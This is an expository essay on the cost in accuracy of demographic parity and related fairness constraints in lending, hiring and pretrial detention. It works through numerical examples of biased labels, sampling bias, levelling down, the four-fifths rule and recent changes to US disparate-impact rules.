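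Cruz and Hardt (2024), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether elaborate methods achieve a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than simple ones. They evaluated thousands of models on several tabular datasets under equalized odds. Taking an accurate unconstrained model and adjusting its decisions separately for each group did at least as well as every other method they could test.

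They also identified two errors that had made other methods look superior: comparing different underlying models and comparing at different tolerances. Their remedy, "unprocessing", is to take the scores from a model trained to be fair and pick the group thresholds that maximise accuracy. This shows how accurate the underlying model is without the constraint, so any two methods can be compared from the same baseline. The same procedure would work for parity studies and settle many claims that parity does not reduce accuracy.

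For demographic parity, theory already gives the corresponding result, because a separate threshold for each group, applied to the true scores, is optimal. The similar performance of the three post-processing methods in the 2024 experiments is consistent with this. If simple thresholds match everything else, a lender with a good model shouldn't expect a cleverer algorithm to remove the loss, which may still be large. The finding doesn't help a lender that isn't allowed to use group membership when it makes decisions.

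*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) questions whether accuracy and fairness conflict at all. In experiments on COMPAS, Adult, German credit and a bank marketing dataset, more accurate models had less "total unfairness", and existing fairness methods only moved unfairness from one metric to another. Jiang and Dobriban's results show such a shift on COMPAS, where enforcing parity cut the gap in acceptance rates among people with positive labels from 0.27 to 0.04 but widened the gap in precision from 0.07 to 0.15. However, total unfairness differs from demographic disparity. Even a perfect classifier violates demographic parity if base rates differ between groups, so better accuracy alone will not produce parity.

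Whether a loss of one or two points is negligible also depends on the baseline. On Adult, exact parity lowers accuracy by 1.7 points from 85%. The unconstrained model is only about nine points more accurate than rejecting everyone, so parity removes nearly a fifth of that gain. If the recorded labels are a fair measure of correct decisions, a lender with 100,000 applicants and the same loss would make 1,700 more mistakes.

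## Whether the loss is real when labels are biased

All the losses reported so far are losses in accuracy on recorded labels, which may not match what the decision-maker wants to know. A hiring file shows whom a manager hired, which may differ from who would have done the job well. An arrest record leaves out offenders the police didn't catch. If such errors fall mainly on one group, the classifier that best fits the record will repeat them. A parity constraint can then lower accuracy on the recorded labels while raising it on the true ones.

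In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) criticize researchers for citing biased labels as a reason to build fair models and then evaluating those models against the same labels. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) repeats the objection and concludes that researchers should remove the bias from their data before measuring accuracy or fairness.

The first premise, that the cost is measured against recorded labels, is true by definition. The second, that those labels are wrong in a way that depends on the group, is a factual claim that may hold in some datasets and not others. Even when both premises hold, demographic parity improves accuracy against the correct labels only for some patterns of label error.

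### A case where parity helps

Suppose two groups are the same size and the true scores in each are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With true labels, the best classifier accepts everyone with a score above 1/2. It accepts half of each group, so it satisfies parity, and its risk is 0.25.

Suppose that 40% of group 0's positives, chosen at random, are recorded as negatives, while group 1's records are correct. A member of group 0 with true score η is then recorded as positive with probability 0.6η, so the group's recorded scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6.

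A lender that trusts the record accepts recorded scores above 0.5. In group 0, this means a true score above 0.5/0.6 = 5/6, so the lender accepts only a sixth of the group, compared with half of group 1. To reach parity, it uses thresholds of 0.5 + t for group 1 and 0.5 − t for group 0. The acceptance rates are then 0.5 − t and (0.1 + t)/0.6, which are equal when t = 0.125. Each reversed decision adds twice the distance of the recorded score from 1/2, and the densities are 1 in group 1 and 1/0.6 in group 0, so on recorded labels

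C(0) = ½ · t² · (1 + 1/0.6) ≈ 0.021.

For the true risk, let θ be the threshold on a group's true scores. The group's true error rate is

∫₀^θ s ds + ∫_θ^1 (1 − s) ds = 1/4 + (θ − 1/2)².

| | No constraint | Exact parity |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on true scores, group 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Threshold on true scores, group 0 | 0.833 | 0.625 |
| Acceptance rates (group 1, group 0) | 50%, 16.7% | 37.5%, 37.5% |
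| Risk on recorded labels | 0.267 | 0.2875 |
| True error rates (group 1, group 0) | 0.25, 0.361 | 0.266, 0.266 |
| Risk on true labels | 0.306 | 0.266 |

Mislabelling raised the true risk by 0.056, and parity reduces it by 0.040. But a lender that tested both classifiers on records with the same errors would find that parity lowers accuracy by two percentage points.

Parity doesn't reduce the risk to 0.25, because it makes the acceptance rates equal but doesn't set their level. The lender still chooses the common rate from the faulty records, which understate group 0's scores, and settles on 37.5% instead of 50%. If it knew the rate of mislabelling, it could divide group 0's recorded scores by 0.6 and reach 0.25. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2020) similarly corrects for biased labels more directly than parity does, by reweighting the training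 data. To use parity, the lender needs to know only that the best decisions would accept both groups equally often.

*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) also covers errors in favour of the advantaged group. In the example, if 40% of group 1's negatives were recorded as positives and group 0's labels were correct, the risks would be exactly the same, with the groups' roles reversed.

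### Cases where parity makes true risk worse

The gain depends on the order of scores within group 0. Random mislabelling lowers every score in proportion, so the people with the best records are still the best applicants. If bias mainly holds back the strongest people, the best applicants may no longer have the best records.

Suppose half of each group is strong, with a true score of 0.9, and half is weak, with a true score of 0.2. Managers record 80% of the successes of group 0's strong members as failures and judge everyone else correctly. The strong members of group 0 then have a recorded score of 0.18, just below the 0.2 of the weak ones. Without a parity constraint, an employer that trusts the record accepts the strong half of group 1 and nobody from group 0. Its true error rate is 15% on group 1 and 55% on group 0, so its true risk is 35%. To reach parity with the smallest increase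 in recorded error, the employer accepts the weak half of group 0. This raises group 0's true error rate to 85% and the overall true risk to 50%.

Although the labels here are biased against group 0 and the two groups' true scores are identical, parity still adds 15 percentage points of true error.

Label errors unrelated to group shrink the measured loss but not the true loss. If a clerk recorded the wrong outcome for a random 20% of people in the earlier uniform example, the measured loss would fall from 0.0125 to 0.0075. The lender would make the same decisions as before, so the loss on true labels would still be 0.0125.

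### When a constraint recovers the best classifier exactly

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) ask when the most accurate constrained classifier on biased data is also the Bayes classifier for the true data. They assume unlimited data and a true Bayes classifier that accepts the same share of both groups and is wrong about every person with the same probability e. Every true score is therefore e or 1 − e, and the base rates are equal. Bias affects only group 0, where some records go missing at a rate that may depend on the true label, and a share ν of the remaining positives are labeled negative.

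Equal opportunity recovers the true optimum under the widest range of conditions. With mislabelling alone, it does so if

2p_0ν(1 − e) < 1 − 2e,

where p_0 is group 0's share of the population. Random mislabelling thins out the positives evenly, so the true Bayes classifier still accepts the same share of recorded positives in each group. If group 0 is at most a third of the population and e is below 1/4, equal opportunity works for any amount of missing data and mislabelling short of erasing a whole class.

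Equalized odds fails under mislabelling because it rules out the true Bayes classifier. Group 0's recorded negatives include good applicants, whom this classifier accepts, so it appears to have too many false positives in group 0.

With mislabelling alone, demographic parity recovers the true Bayes classifier whenever equal opportunity does. Changing a label doesn't change who is in a group or whom a classifier accepts, so the true Bayes classifier still satisfies parity. If the lender lowered both acceptance rates by a small amount, the recorded risk would change by 1 − 2e − 2p_0ν(1 − e) per unit, which is positive under exactly the condition given above for equal opportunity. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) gives a general condition for parity that reduces to the same inequality when no records are missing. Blum and Stangl also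 call parity inadequate under mislabelling, but the case they work out involves missing records, and the claim is wrong for mislabelling alone.

For example, suppose the groups are of equal size, e = 0.1, and half of each group has the high score. If half of group 0's positives are mislabelled, its high scorers have a recorded score of 0.45, and an unconstrained lender rejects the whole group. The lender's true risk across both groups is then 30%. Parity lowers this to 10%, the true Bayes risk.

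Recovery is complete here but only partial in the uniform example because only the uniform example includes people with intermediate true scores. When all true scores are 0.1 or 0.9, any threshold between them produces the same decisions. With uniform scores, an eighth of each group lies between the ideal threshold of 0.5 and the lender's threshold of 0.625.

Sharma and Deshpande's proofs rely on this gap. For equal opportunity, they let the noise vary between people up to a limit below 1/2, as long as base rates remain equal. They also cover arbitrary score distributions if the classifier may decline to decide uncertain cases. For restricted families of classifiers, they require that the best classifier remain the best after small distortions of the scores.

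The paper also covers repeated bias, for example when each round of biased decisions supplies the next round's labels. With e = 0.2 and groups of equal size, the inequality holds for mislabelling of up to 75% of positives. If each round mislabels a fifth of the remaining positives, the total passes 75% in the seventh round, and neither constraint recovers the optimum from then on.

### Correct labels from a biased sample

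Sampling bias leaves every label correct but gives the lender an unrepresentative mix of people. Blum and Stangl's case against parity uses this kind of bias. Half of each group is positive and the features determine the label, but half of group 0's positives are missing from the data, so only a third of its remaining records are positive.

An unconstrained lender still learns a perfect classifier despite the missing records. But that classifier accepts a third of group 0's records and half of group 1's, so it appears to violate parity. If the groups are equally large in the population, the correction that adds the fewest errors is to also accept a quarter of group 0's negatives. Enforcing parity this way raises the true risk from zero to 6.25%.

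The lender could avoid this by measuring acceptance rates among all its applicants, including those without a recorded outcome. Sharma and Deshpande's proof uses acceptance rates for the whole population, before any records go missing. This explains why they find that parity can recover the optimum under sampling bias, while Blum and Stangl find that it can't.

Wick and colleagues tested both approaches on simulated data in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019). They made positives rarer in the protected group's training data, while the test data had no such bias. Methods that enforced parity on the training data overcorrected and disadvantaged the other group. Their own method enforced parity on a large set of unlabelled people and stayed close to equal acceptance rates. It needs unlabelled data that are free of the bias. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, one reviewer called a similar assumption,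 that these data are fair, a critical limitation.

The table lists which methods can recover the true optimum in Blum and Stangl's setting, provided that the labels aren't too noisy and group 0 isn't too large. Reweighting gives group 0's recorded positives more weight until they are as common as group 1's.

| Method | Positives missing | Positives mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
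| Equalized odds | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parity, measured on the biased sample | No | Yes | No |
| Parity, measured on the whole population | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, study samples in which a group is under-represented. They start with a constraint that equalises error rates. Suppose an unconstrained model is wrong about 10% of the sample's majority group and 30% of its minority group, and the constrained model is wrong about 22% of each. By their theorem, the constraint lowers the overall error only if the sample's majority group makes up less than 40% of the population where the lender will use the model. Mild under-representation is therefore not enough for the constraint to lower the overall error.

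They then trained classifiers on COMPAS with and without equalized odds. On test data rebalanced so that four groups, defined by sex and race, were equally large, the constraint raised accuracy from 63.4% to 65.2%. On test data with the original mix, it lowered accuracy from 66.8% to 66.0%. The relevant result depends on where a court will use the classifier. For defendants in Broward County, it may be the result on the original mix.

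### Ideal data

Dutta and colleagues put the bias in the features and assume correct labels. They prove that, when equal opportunity lowers accuracy on the given data, there is always an "ideal" distribution for the disadvantaged group on which the constrained classifier is both fair and optimal. (The proof uses a standard approximation to error rates.)

In the earlier example, the single normally distributed feature averages 4 in both groups among people who would repay. Among those who would default, it averages 1 in group 0 and 0 in group 1. The best cut-off for group 0 is 2.5, with an error rate of 6.7%. Dutta and colleagues keep group 1's best cut-off of 2, so equal opportunity requires the same cut-off in group 0, which raises group 0's error rate to 9.1%. If group 0's defaulters averaged 0 instead of 1, a cut-off of 2 would be optimal for group 0, with an error rate of 2.3%.

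But the lender's present applicants don't have those features. Their labels are correct by assumption, so the constrained classifier does misclassify 9.1% of them. The theorem gives a lender a target for collecting better data, but the current loss is still real. Dutta and colleagues also note that the ideal distribution is not unique, and suggest choosing one close to the observed data. Almost any threshold is optimal for some imaginable population, so the fact that parity's thresholds are optimal for one is weak evidence that parity corrects an actual bias.

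### How much bias parity needs

Recorded data alone can't settle whether parity helps. In the first example, the lender sees recorded scores between 0 and 0.6 in group 0. If those records are correct, parity adds 0.021 to the true risk, and if 40% of positives are mislabelled, it removes 0.040. For a mislabelled share ν, the change in true risk is about

0.112 − 0.091/(1 − ν).

This is zero when ν is about 0.19. A lender defending parity on grounds of accuracy therefore needs evidence that the records miss more than about a fifth of group 0's positives, and miss them roughly at random.

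Wick and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations based on COMPAS. They treated the recorded labels as true and added bias to them. When they resampled the data to equalise base rates, the fairer classifiers scored better on the true labels, and the advantage grew with the amount of bias. When they kept the original base rates, fairness reduced accuracy on the true labels, measured by the F-score, at low levels of added bias and improved it only when the added bias was large enough. The experiment tests the effect of parity under a given bias but doesn't measure how biased the original COMPAS labels are.

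Moderate mislabelling may also lower accuracy only slightly, leaving little for parity to recover. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments that relabelled positives in the disadvantaged group as negatives. They measured a logistic regression's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on positives and on negatives. With 20% of those positives relabelled, it went from 0.67 to 0.68 on COMPAS and from 0.77 to 0.76 on Adult with groups defined by gender. With 80% relabelled, it fell to 0.58 on COMPAS and 0.73 on Adult.

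The COMPAS data lack evidence about crimes that never led to an arrest. About 52% of African-American defendants and 39% of white defendants have a recorded reoffence. If the police recorded every African-American reoffender, the true rates would be equal only if they missed a quarter of white reoffenders. Blum and Stangl cite research showing that, for some alleged crimes, arrest rates differ greatly between groups that offend at similar rates. This makes such a gap in recording plausible, but estimating it for COMPAS would require data on the offences that make up its label.

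### Accurate records of unjust outcomes

Unequal base rates can also reflect real differences in outcomes. Suppose employers have kept one group out of well-paid jobs, and its members default on loans more often as a result. The lender's records of those defaults are correct. Relabelling some defaulters as people who repaid might describe a fairer world, but the lender would still lose the money, and parity would still add errors.

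Wick and colleagues assume in their main experiments that true labels are independent of the protected group, and they defend this for qualities such as intelligence and potential. The assumption can hold for potential and fail for repayment, because repayment also depends on what a person earns. Whether a label is biased therefore depends on what it is supposed to measure. For example, promotion records may accurately show who was promoted but be a biased measure of ability.

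The labels in the law school dataset are past admission decisions, so they may contain the decision-makers' bias. The Adult labels are incomes, and if the census recorded them correctly, a classifier that predicts an income below $50,000 for a woman who earns less than that is correct, even if she is underpaid. The measured loss of about 1.7 percentage points is then a real loss of accuracy in predicting income.

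*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates historical bias, which changes people's actual circumstances, as distinct from errors in measuring them. Enforcing parity to counteract this bias lowered accuracy only slightly when the bias entered through one feature, but considerably when it entered through another. So the accuracy lost to parity can be large even when past injustice explains the whole gap between two groups, and accepting that loss has to be justified by something other than the number of errors.

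## Who bears the added errors, and what an error count leaves out

The accuracy lost to parity is averaged over the whole population, so a small average can hide a large loss in a small group. In the uniform example, when group 0 makes up a tenth of applicants, exact parity adds only 0.0045 to the risk, but this increase is split very unequally between the two groups.

| | Group 0 (10%) | Group 1 (90%) |
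|---|---|---|
| Threshold | from 0.50 to 0.32 | from 0.50 to 0.52 |
| Acceptance rate | from 37.5% to 60% | from 62.5% to 60% |
| Error rate | from 0.2875 to 0.3280 | from 0.2875 to 0.2880 |
| Added error | 0.0405 | 0.0005 |

The added error per person is 81 times as high in group 0 as in the other group. Each threshold moves in inverse proportion to the size of its group, and the added error per person grows with the square of the move. If both groups have similar densities near 1/2, a group one-ninth the size of the other therefore has 9² times as much added error per person. As group 0 shrinks, the total added error approaches zero, but the rise in group 0's error rate approaches 0.05, four times the rise with equal groups.

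### Which errors, and who is worse off

The two groups also bear different kinds of added error. Among 10,000 applicants, the lender accepts 225 more people from group 0 and 225 fewer from group 1. Of the new borrowers in group 0, about 133 will default and 92 will repay, so false positives rise and false negatives fall. Of the people the lender now turns away in group 1, about 115 would have repaid and 110 would have defaulted, so false negatives rise in that group.

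Whether a false positive harms the person who receives it depends on the decision. Someone who can't repay a loan may end up with debts and a worse credit record. Someone who gets a place on a training course and doesn't finish it may still have learned something, and the college bears most of the cost. If acceptance always helps, parity moves 225 benefits from group 1 to group 0, and "added error" misdescribes what happens to group 0. If acceptance helps only those who repay, group 0 gains 92 good loans and 133 bad ones.

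### When the two errors have different costs

Misclassification risk gives both errors the same weight. Suppose instead that a false positive has weight 2c and a false negative has weight 2(1 − c), so that c = 1/2 gives the usual risk. Accepting someone with score η has an expected loss of 2c(1 − η), and rejecting them has an expected loss of 2(1 − c)η. Accepting has the lower expected loss when η > c, so c is the break-even score. A lender that loses seven dollars on a default for every three it earns on a repaid loan has c = 0.7.

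Reversing a decision now adds 2|η − c| instead of |2η − 1|. The rest of the derivation stays the same, and the thresholds under parity are

θ_1 = c + t/(2p_1) and θ_0 = c − t/(2p_0).

The table applies this to the uniform example with groups of equal size.

| Break-even point c | Acceptance without parity (group 1, group 0) | Thresholds under parity (group 1, group 0) | Common acceptance rate | Cost of exact parity |
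|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.5%, 37.5% | 0.6, 0.4 | 50% | 0.0125 |
| 0.7 | 37.5%, 12.5% | 0.8, 0.6 | 25% | 0.0125 |
| 0.9 | 12.5%, 0% | 1, 0.8 | 0% | 0.00625 |

At c = 0.7 the cost is the same as before, but different people bear it. The new borrowers in group 0 have scores between 0.6 and 0.7, so most of them will repay. Group 0's error rate falls by 3.75 percentage points, while group 1's rises by 6.25. The lender still loses money on the new borrowers because their chance of repaying is below its break-even point.

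At c = 0.9, a lender bound by demographic parity does best by refusing everyone. The strongest applicants in the two groups have scores of 1 and 0.8, which average 0.9, and every lower-ranked pair averages less. All lending stops, but the accuracy cost is half that in the other rows.

### Pretrial detention in Broward County

In 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the harm parity would have caused in detention decisions, where the two errors are detaining someone needlessly and releasing someone who commits a violent crime. Using records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, they trained a logistic regression on every available feature except race to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. For each of three fairness criteria, they chose the thresholds that satisfied the criterion and would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30%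 of all defendants, the share that COMPAS, the county's risk tool, had rated medium or high risk. They repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the data and compared each fair rule with a single threshold that also detained 30% overall.

| Rule | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
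| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants, whereas equal detention rates required detaining 30% of each group. Parity therefore meant detaining more lower-risk white defendants, about 5% of all defendants, and releasing the same number of higher-risk black defendants. The 9% is a relative increase, not nine percentage points.

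These are estimates for a rule that no court used. They hold the number of detainees fixed, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove is equivalent to choosing some break-even point c. They also treat arrests as a record of violent crime, so the doubts about biased labels apply. Still, the example shows a harm that the two groups' error rates don't measure, because those rates count only defendants, and the victims of the additional crimes may not be defendants.

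### What happens to borrowers afterwards

A loan also changes the borrower's later prospects. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model this in one step. A borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default, while a rejected applicant's score stays the same. In their simulation, repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150. A borrower with repayment probability η can then expect a change of

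75η − 150(1 − η) = 225η − 150,

which is positive only if η is above 2/3. Liu and colleagues speak of active harm if a policy lowers a group's average credit score, and of relative harm if the average ends up lower than it would have without a fairness constraint.

Without parity, the lender with c = 0.7 accepts only people who can expect to gain. The table shows the effect on group 0 under those point values.

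| Policy | Threshold for group 0 | Change in group 0's average credit score |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.70 | +2.3 |
| Exact parity, groups of equal size | 0.60 | +1.9 |
| Exact parity, group 0 is 10% of applicants | 0.52 | −0.5 |

Parity causes relative harm in the second row and active harm in the third. Exact parity causes active harm when group 0 makes up less than a sixth of applicants, and it beats the unconstrained policy only when group 0 makes up more than two thirds. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that exact parity causes active harm whenever the disadvantaged group is small enough, provided that lending to that group at the other group's unconstrained rate would lower the disadvantaged group's average score. The lender cares little about losses on a small group, so it satisfies parity mainly by lending more to that group.

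They then simulated lending with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using a population that was 18% black and 82% white. When the bank's loss on a default was four times its profit on a repaid loan, parity lowered the average credit score of black borrowers. When the loss was ten times the profit, parity did not lower the average, because the bank was more cautious with everyone. Equal opportunity did not lower it in either case.

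The score distributions were real, but the point changes and the bank's profits were assumed. The model also leaves out any harm from refusal, such as a lost chance to start a business. If the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, parity causes harm in fewer cases, which fits the earlier finding that parity can help when labels are biased. For a lender that can predict outcomes well, Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct policy of maximising the group's average score change, subject to a limit on lost profit.

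Delayed effects can also work in favour of fairness. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, compare policies on the populations that each policy creates. On that comparison, a policy that looks optimal on past data can turn out worse than a fairer one for both the lender and fairness. For a rule that only raises acceptance rates, this happens if disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point would cost the lender less to serve later if accepted than if rejected. For a rule like demographic parity, which may also lower the advantaged group's rate, the lender's gain on one group must also outweigh its loss on the other. In their experiments with credit data, policies that gave fairness only a small weight did worse than fairer ones on both counts when the lender's costs came only from the loans it made.

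If the lender measures accuracy, its later gains can come from borrowers becoming worse off. A borrower whose chance of repaying falls from 0.5 to 0.2 after a default is easier to classify, because the lowest possible error for that person also falls from 0.5 to 0.2. So an accuracy loss from parity that shrinks over time does not by itself show that borrowers are better off.

### Levelling down

When the lender with c = 0.9 stops lending, group 1 loses its loans and group 0 gains nothing. Philosophers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that fairness methods do something similar by default. Parity requires equal rates but doesn't specify how high they should be. Maximizing accuracy determines the level, and it reverses the least certain decisions in both groups because those reversals reduce accuracy the least.

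Their main example is a cancer screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. A hospital can catch more cancers among Black patients by lowering their threshold for follow-up checks. Some gap may remain if the hospital stops there to avoid too many false alarms. It could close that gap by missing more cancers among white patients, which would help no one.

The same objection applies to the lender with a 10% minority. Rejecting 225 more people in group 1 does not help anyone in group 0. The lender could keep accepting those people, still accept 60% of group 0, and have a disparity of only 2.5 percentage points.

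Mittelstadt and colleagues tested how standard software behaves by running the introductory example from Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, on the Adult data with deeper decision trees. The parity constraint raised women's acceptance rate and lowered men's. Researchers usually report only the gap between the two rates, so readers can't tell how each rate changed.

One proposed alternative to equal acceptance rates is a minimum rate for every group. On the Adult dataset, raising this minimum brought women's rate up to men's without lowering men's, but with a larger loss of accuracy than equalizing the rates. In the uniform example, levelling up multiplies the accuracy loss from exact parity by 1/p_1. The loss doubles when the groups are the same size, but rises only from 0.0045 to 0.0050 with a 10% minority, so accuracy is a weak reason to lower the majority's rate when the minority is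 small.

But levelling up puts all the added errors in group 0. With c = 0.7 and the point values above, it would lower group 0's average credit score by 1.4 points instead of 0.5. The case for levelling up is strong when acceptance is a benefit but weak when acceptance can do harm.

Another reply, from *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024), is that limited resources can force levelling down, since an institution can't select everyone. A college that has filled its 100 places can admit another applicant only by turning someone else away. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept part of this. They allow that levelling down may be justified to remove an entrenched advantage in access to scarce goods, and give the example of funding for men's college sports. They also allow it as a protest, as when a county in Oregon stopped issuing any marriage licences until the state settled whether same-sex couples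 could marry. They object to levelling down that nobody chose or defended.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests keeping the requirement of equal expected benefits but adding a baseline for each group, which rules out levelling down. Switching to another theory of justice doesn't rule it out by itself. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) considers the view that everyone should have enough, and notes that a test that requires the same share of people in each group to have enough can still be met by lowering the share in every group.

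Levelling down has also occurred outside experiments on benchmark data. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers some advertisements so that the audience would better match the eligible population. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change reduced the disparities measured under the settlement, but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities.

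### The four-fifths rule

The law rarely requires exact parity. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which American federal agencies adopted in 1978, treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. This threshold is a rule of thumb for investigators, and an employer can lose a case despite meeting it or justify a selection test that misses it.

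As a constraint, the rule requires group 0's acceptance rate to be at least 0.8 times group 1's. This is still linear in the classifier's decisions, so the earlier method works with one change:

θ_1 = 1/2 + 0.8t/(2p_1) and θ_0 = 1/2 − t/(2p_0).

In the uniform example with equal groups, the Bayes classifier's ratio is 37.5/62.5 = 0.6, which is below the required 0.8. The thresholds that reach 0.8 with the least added risk are about 0.549 for group 1 and 0.439 for group 0, which accept 56.4% and 45.1% of each group respectively. They add about 0.0038 to the risk, less than a third of the 0.0125 that exact parity adds. The thresholds average slightly less than 1/2 because accepting more people from both groups brings the ratio closer to 1.

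The four-fifths rule is harder to meet for a selective decision-maker. At c = 0.7 the difference in acceptance rates is still 25 percentage points, but the ratio is only 0.33. The loss from exact parity is the same as before, while the loss from the four-fifths rule doubles to about 0.0075.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

Failing a numerical test is usually only the start of a disparate-impact case. The US housing department (HUD) has had a test since 2013 that shifts the burden of proof between the parties, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). The plaintiff must first show that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The defendant must then show that the practice serves a legitimate need. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would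 also serve that need. Employment law has a similar sequence.

Accuracy matters most in the last step, because a lender will argue that a fairer model predicts defaults less well. The trade-off curve helps to judge that argument. In the uniform example with equal groups, removing the first five points of disparity adds one error per 2,000 decisions, so a lender would find it hard to justify keeping that disparity on grounds of accuracy. Its test set would often be too small to detect the loss.

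The curve can mislead in both directions, though. It is based on separate thresholds for each group, and a lender that is not allowed to use them will make at least as many errors at the same disparity. But real models are rarely on the curve, so a lender that trains many models may find one with a smaller disparity and no loss of accuracy. The lender then cannot justify keeping the old model by arguing that parity reduces accuracy.

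### Federal rules in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing these rules. The executive order of April 2025 directs them to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum extent possible", according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers federally funded programmes, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

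For housing, HUD (2026) proposed on January 14 to delete its disparate-impact regulations, including the burden-shifting test, and leave disparate-impact questions to the courts. This was still a proposal on April 27, when Lehman (2026) described its likely effects in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*. Deleting the regulations would not stop private plaintiffs from suing landlords for disparate impact, because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims, as the housing agencies' association NCSHA notes. Private plaintiffs can also still sue employers, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991.

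Lenders' position is less settled. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has eliminated or narrowed three protections in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit for the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.
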